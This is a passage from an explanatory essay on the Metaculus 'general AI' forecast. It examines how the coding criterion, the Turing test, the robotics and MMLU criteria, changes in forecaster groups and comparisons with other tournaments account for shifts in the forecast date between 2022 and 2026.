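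Those dates may reflect little of what forecasters believed in 2025. The question had 139 forecasters in March and 141 in October, so few new people were joining, and some of the older forecasts may have been out of date. The lower quartile was also close to the current date in both July and October, so about a quarter of the forecast probability was on dates that had already passed or were about to arrive. The olympiad results of November 2026 suggest that models have since gained the ability the question covers, but someone would still have to run the competition-level problems and publish the score to settle this on the benchmark itself.

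## How much the coding criterion affects the forecast date

The strongest models of late 2026 can very likely solve more than 90% of interview-level problems, but that alone cannot resolve the general AI question. One system must also pass the Turing test, the robotics test and MMLU. If *T* is the date of resolution, then

$$T \ge \max(T_{\text{Turing}},\ T_{\text{robotics}},\ T_{\text{MMLU}},\ T_{\text{APPS}})$$

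The first general AI system may arrive after every criterion has been met, because different systems may have met different criteria. A chatbot that passes the Turing test and a robot that assembles the model Ferrari count only if they are parts of one unified system.

The chance that the question resolves by a given year is therefore at most the chance that its least likely criterion is met by then, as long as whoever declares the criteria met applies them literally. How far it falls below that limit depends on how closely the criteria are related.

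Suppose a forecaster thinks the chances of meeting each criterion by some year are 0.6 for the Turing test, 0.4 for robotics, 0.95 for MMLU and 0.7 for APPS. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.16. If any system that meets a harder criterion also meets the easier ones, the chance of meeting all four is the lowest of the individual chances, 0.4. The table shows how the chance of meeting all four changes when one of the individual chances rises to 0.99.

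| Change | If independent | If harder criteria imply easier ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| APPS from 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Turing test from 0.6 to 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Robotics from 0.4 to 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The truth is probably between the two columns. Better reasoning helps with all four tests, but a robot also needs good hands and eyes. In either column, near-certainty about coding helps much less than near-certainty about robotics.

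Progress in coding could move the forecast date even if the APPS clause itself hardly mattered. A forecaster may take it as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general, or expect AI that can program to speed up research on robots.

### How the forecast has moved

The early history of the forecast date is uncertain. Forum users in the spring of 2022 gave Metaculus's date for AGI as 2032 in 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and 2036 when they wrote, after a sudden six-year fall. Those figures probably come from the question on weakly general AI. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022, quote a team that described a six-year fall that year in the "Weak AGI" median. The same team gave Metaculus's date for AGI as 2042, after a recent 15-year fall. That would put the general AI forecast at about 2057 before the fall, which does not fit the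 forum's figures.

The record is more reliable from October 2022 onward. In the table, "middle half" means the range between the lower and upper quartiles of the community prediction.

| Date | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | Unknown | Unknown |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
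| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Unknown | About 1,800 |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | About 1,900 |
| By July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

The median forecast date on Metaculus fell by almost two years between December 2024 and February 2025. It then rose by more than three years by late October and changed little until about June 2026, when it was February 2033. It dropped again within weeks. The latest known date, 8 November 2030, comes from a Metaculus list of AI questions.

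In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the question had an expected date of about 2036, more than three years later than the Metaculus median in March. The two forecasts may be closer than they look, because an expected date is a mean, and a small chance of a very distant date moves a mean more than a median.

### Why the date moved later in 2025

Models became much better at programming in 2025, yet the forecast date for general AI moved later. If forecasters had considered coding the main obstacle, the date should have moved earlier. Other Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 also suggest that forecasters expected the coding criterion to be met well before the others.

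| Event | Median forecast in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI solves over 80% of competition-level APPS problems on the first try | May 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 |
| AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | May 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 |

The dates for weakly general AI and general AI are both on the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The Turing test date comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

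Forecasters expected AI to master the hardest APPS problems six years before the general AI question would resolve, so the easier interview-level criterion is very unlikely to have determined their forecast date for general AI. They expected the Turing test question to resolve four years before the general AI question, even though only the Turing test question requires expert judges. The robotics criterion most likely explains the remaining gap, though the requirement for a single system could also explain it.

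However, different groups of people made these forecasts. 141 people had answered the APPS question and 175 the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for the question on general AI. Meeting several criteria together should also take longer than meeting any one of them, even if none is much slower to meet than the others. If two independent criteria each have an even chance of being met by 2029, the chance that both are met by then is one in four.

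Some of the delay may reflect the passing of time. In February 2025, forecasters put a 25% probability on dates before October 2026. If they had spread it evenly over those 20 months, about 10 percentage points would have been on dates that had passed by late October 2025. Removing those points and scaling up the rest would move the median to roughly the end of 2031, about halfway to June 2033. The real effect was probably smaller, since people tend to put less probability on the next few months than on later ones. The passing of time also cannot explain why the upper quartile moved from 2038 to 2045.

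New forecasters may have contributed too. About 300 joined between February and October 2025, and they could have moved the median even if nobody else changed their mind. Forum users in 2022 likewise could not tell how much newcomers had contributed when the forecast date moved earlier and the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in about a month.

Changes to the question are a weaker explanation. Relaxing the MMLU requirement made the question easier, which should have moved the forecast date earlier. A change to the closing date would have had little effect on the median, because in February 2025 forecasters put only 1.7% of the probability beyond the scheduled close in December 2199.

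The drop in mid-2026 has no clear cause, but the APPS clause probably didn't cause it. The weakly general AI question has no coding test, and its median fell at about the same time, from June 2028 to September 2027. Forecasters were probably reacting to news about AI in general.

### The other three criteria in 2026

Models have passed short Turing tests. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 people, in which each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a model at the same time and then decided which was the person. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when a detailed prompt told it what sort of character to play, and 36% of the time without that prompt. The researchers also ran a 15-minute version.

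The general AI question requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which is much harder than the tests behind the well-known results. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 paper on AI copies of people's personalities, notes that those results come from text conversations lasting minutes, with judges who weren't recruited to be adversarial. The paper also notes that judges familiar with language models were better at spotting them.

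Speech may be a further obstacle. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 judgements of conversations with nine spoken-dialogue systems and 28 people. The systems understood what people said well enough, but none passed as human, mainly because of their tone of voice, emotional expression and manner. The Metaculus criterion is less demanding here because it covers audio files sent in a messaging app, not live calls.

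Nobody appears to have published a successful two-hour adversarial test. That is weak evidence about what the newest models could do, because GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025 and a proper test needs skilled judges, human participants and a lot of time.

The robotics criterion, which involves building a detailed 1:8 scale Ferrari, looks further off. *JARVIS* (2026) introduced a test in which AI systems control a robot that builds LEGO models from picture-only manuals. The researchers chose 50 of its 236,679 tasks for interactive trials. The nine AI models performed much worse on longer builds and struggled to correct mistakes. Both weaknesses matter for the Ferrari because it is a long build. No robot is known to have built it, or an equivalent kit, without human help.

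MMLU is the easiest of the three, since leading models were already scoring around 90% in 2024. Progress on it surprised participants in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given a 25% chance to the score models later achieved. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given it 7.2%.

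### A similar question with a video game in place of the car

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran for four months and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, using four criteria much like those on Metaculus. A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields and show "high competency" on interview-level APPS problems. It also had to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, a criterion that replaced Metaculus's model-car task.

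The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Both groups were very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for experts. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered this question.

The tournament question replaced the model car in Metaculus's question with a video game, which should have led to earlier dates if robotics was delaying the forecast. But when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040, compared with 2046 for the tournament's experts and 2060 for its superforecasters. The difference in forecasters evidently mattered more than the difference in criteria, so the comparison cannot show how much the model car delays the date. It shows even less about the effect of APPS, because both questions include it.

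The two sets of forecasts were not fully independent either. One tournament team argued for deferring to the Metaculus community, among others, unless there was a strong reason not to. The superforecasters' later date also deserves some scepticism. On four AI questions that have since resolved, including ones about MMLU and the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the field gave 24.6%.

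A better experiment would ask the same people to forecast the date with and without the APPS clause. A commenter on the forum post *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, which labelled Barnett's criteria "Barnettian AGI", proposed a similar set of Metaculus questions that differed only in their definition of AGI.

### Do the four tests amount to general intelligence?

Critics of the question argue that a system could pass four separate tests without being general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still qualify. The market resolves "no" if its creator is comfortable calling the system that passes AGI. It stood at 76% in April 2026, which suggests that its traders expected the system to fall short of AGI, though very little play money was at stake.

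Commenters on the AGI definitions post made related objections. One pointed out that developers can tune a system to any fixed test. Another argued that a test of general intelligence should measure the ability to learn, because babies know very little and become intelligent by learning. The complaint in the post itself is the opposite, that most people would fail many of the proposed tests even though a definition of general intelligence ought to include most people.

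The question requires a "unified" system, which rules out bundling narrow products together. This does not fully resolve the objection about learning, because developers could train a single model on all four skills and still leave it poor at a fifth.

The adversarial Turing test requires more generality than APPS does, because judges can raise any subject and even teach the system a new game during the conversation. Judges could also ask for a program, so APPS adds comparatively little. But a Turing test rewards imitation. Ben Bergen, who worked on the UC San Diego experiments, said the models succeeded by making the kinds of mistakes a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group that based its definition of AGI on an adversarial Turing test, acknowledged that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become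 highly capable and economically valuable.

Barnett also came to prefer a Turing test. In a reply to the AGI definitions post, Barnett told readers that a definition was "out of date". The reply quoted the label "Barnettian AGI", so it referred to the general AI question, not the weakly general one. The replacement question, which opened on 19 July 2022, has no coding, robotics or multiple-choice test. It requires a conversation of at least two hours in which the judges and the human participants all have expert knowledge of AI and how it fails. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, it would pass if half of the judges picked one of the humans as the most likely machine.

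### The fine print and the title

The APPS criterion should have little effect on the forecast date. Some forecasters may go by the title, "the first general AI system", and give a date for their own idea of AGI without considering APPS. Those who read the criteria have to consider it, but they had good reason to expect that AI would meet it early.

There is some evidence that definitions influence forecasts. In October 2025, the page of Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) listed a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" with a forecast of a 96% chance of parity before 2040. At about the same time, the forecast for the general AI question had a 25% chance of a date after June 2045. Forecasters who relied only on the titles would probably not give such different answers, although the two questions attracted different groups and some of the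 forecasts may have been old.

The gap was even larger among the tournament's superforecasters. Their median forecast was that "advanced AI", as defined by the four tests, would arrive by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change to the economy. The definitions may not account for all of the difference, because 78 superforecasters answered the survey, more than twice as many as answered the tournament question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

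Readers often interpret the forecast loosely. One summary presented the Metaculus date as the year AI would be better than humans at all relevant tasks, and a forum user objected that the criteria did not require this.
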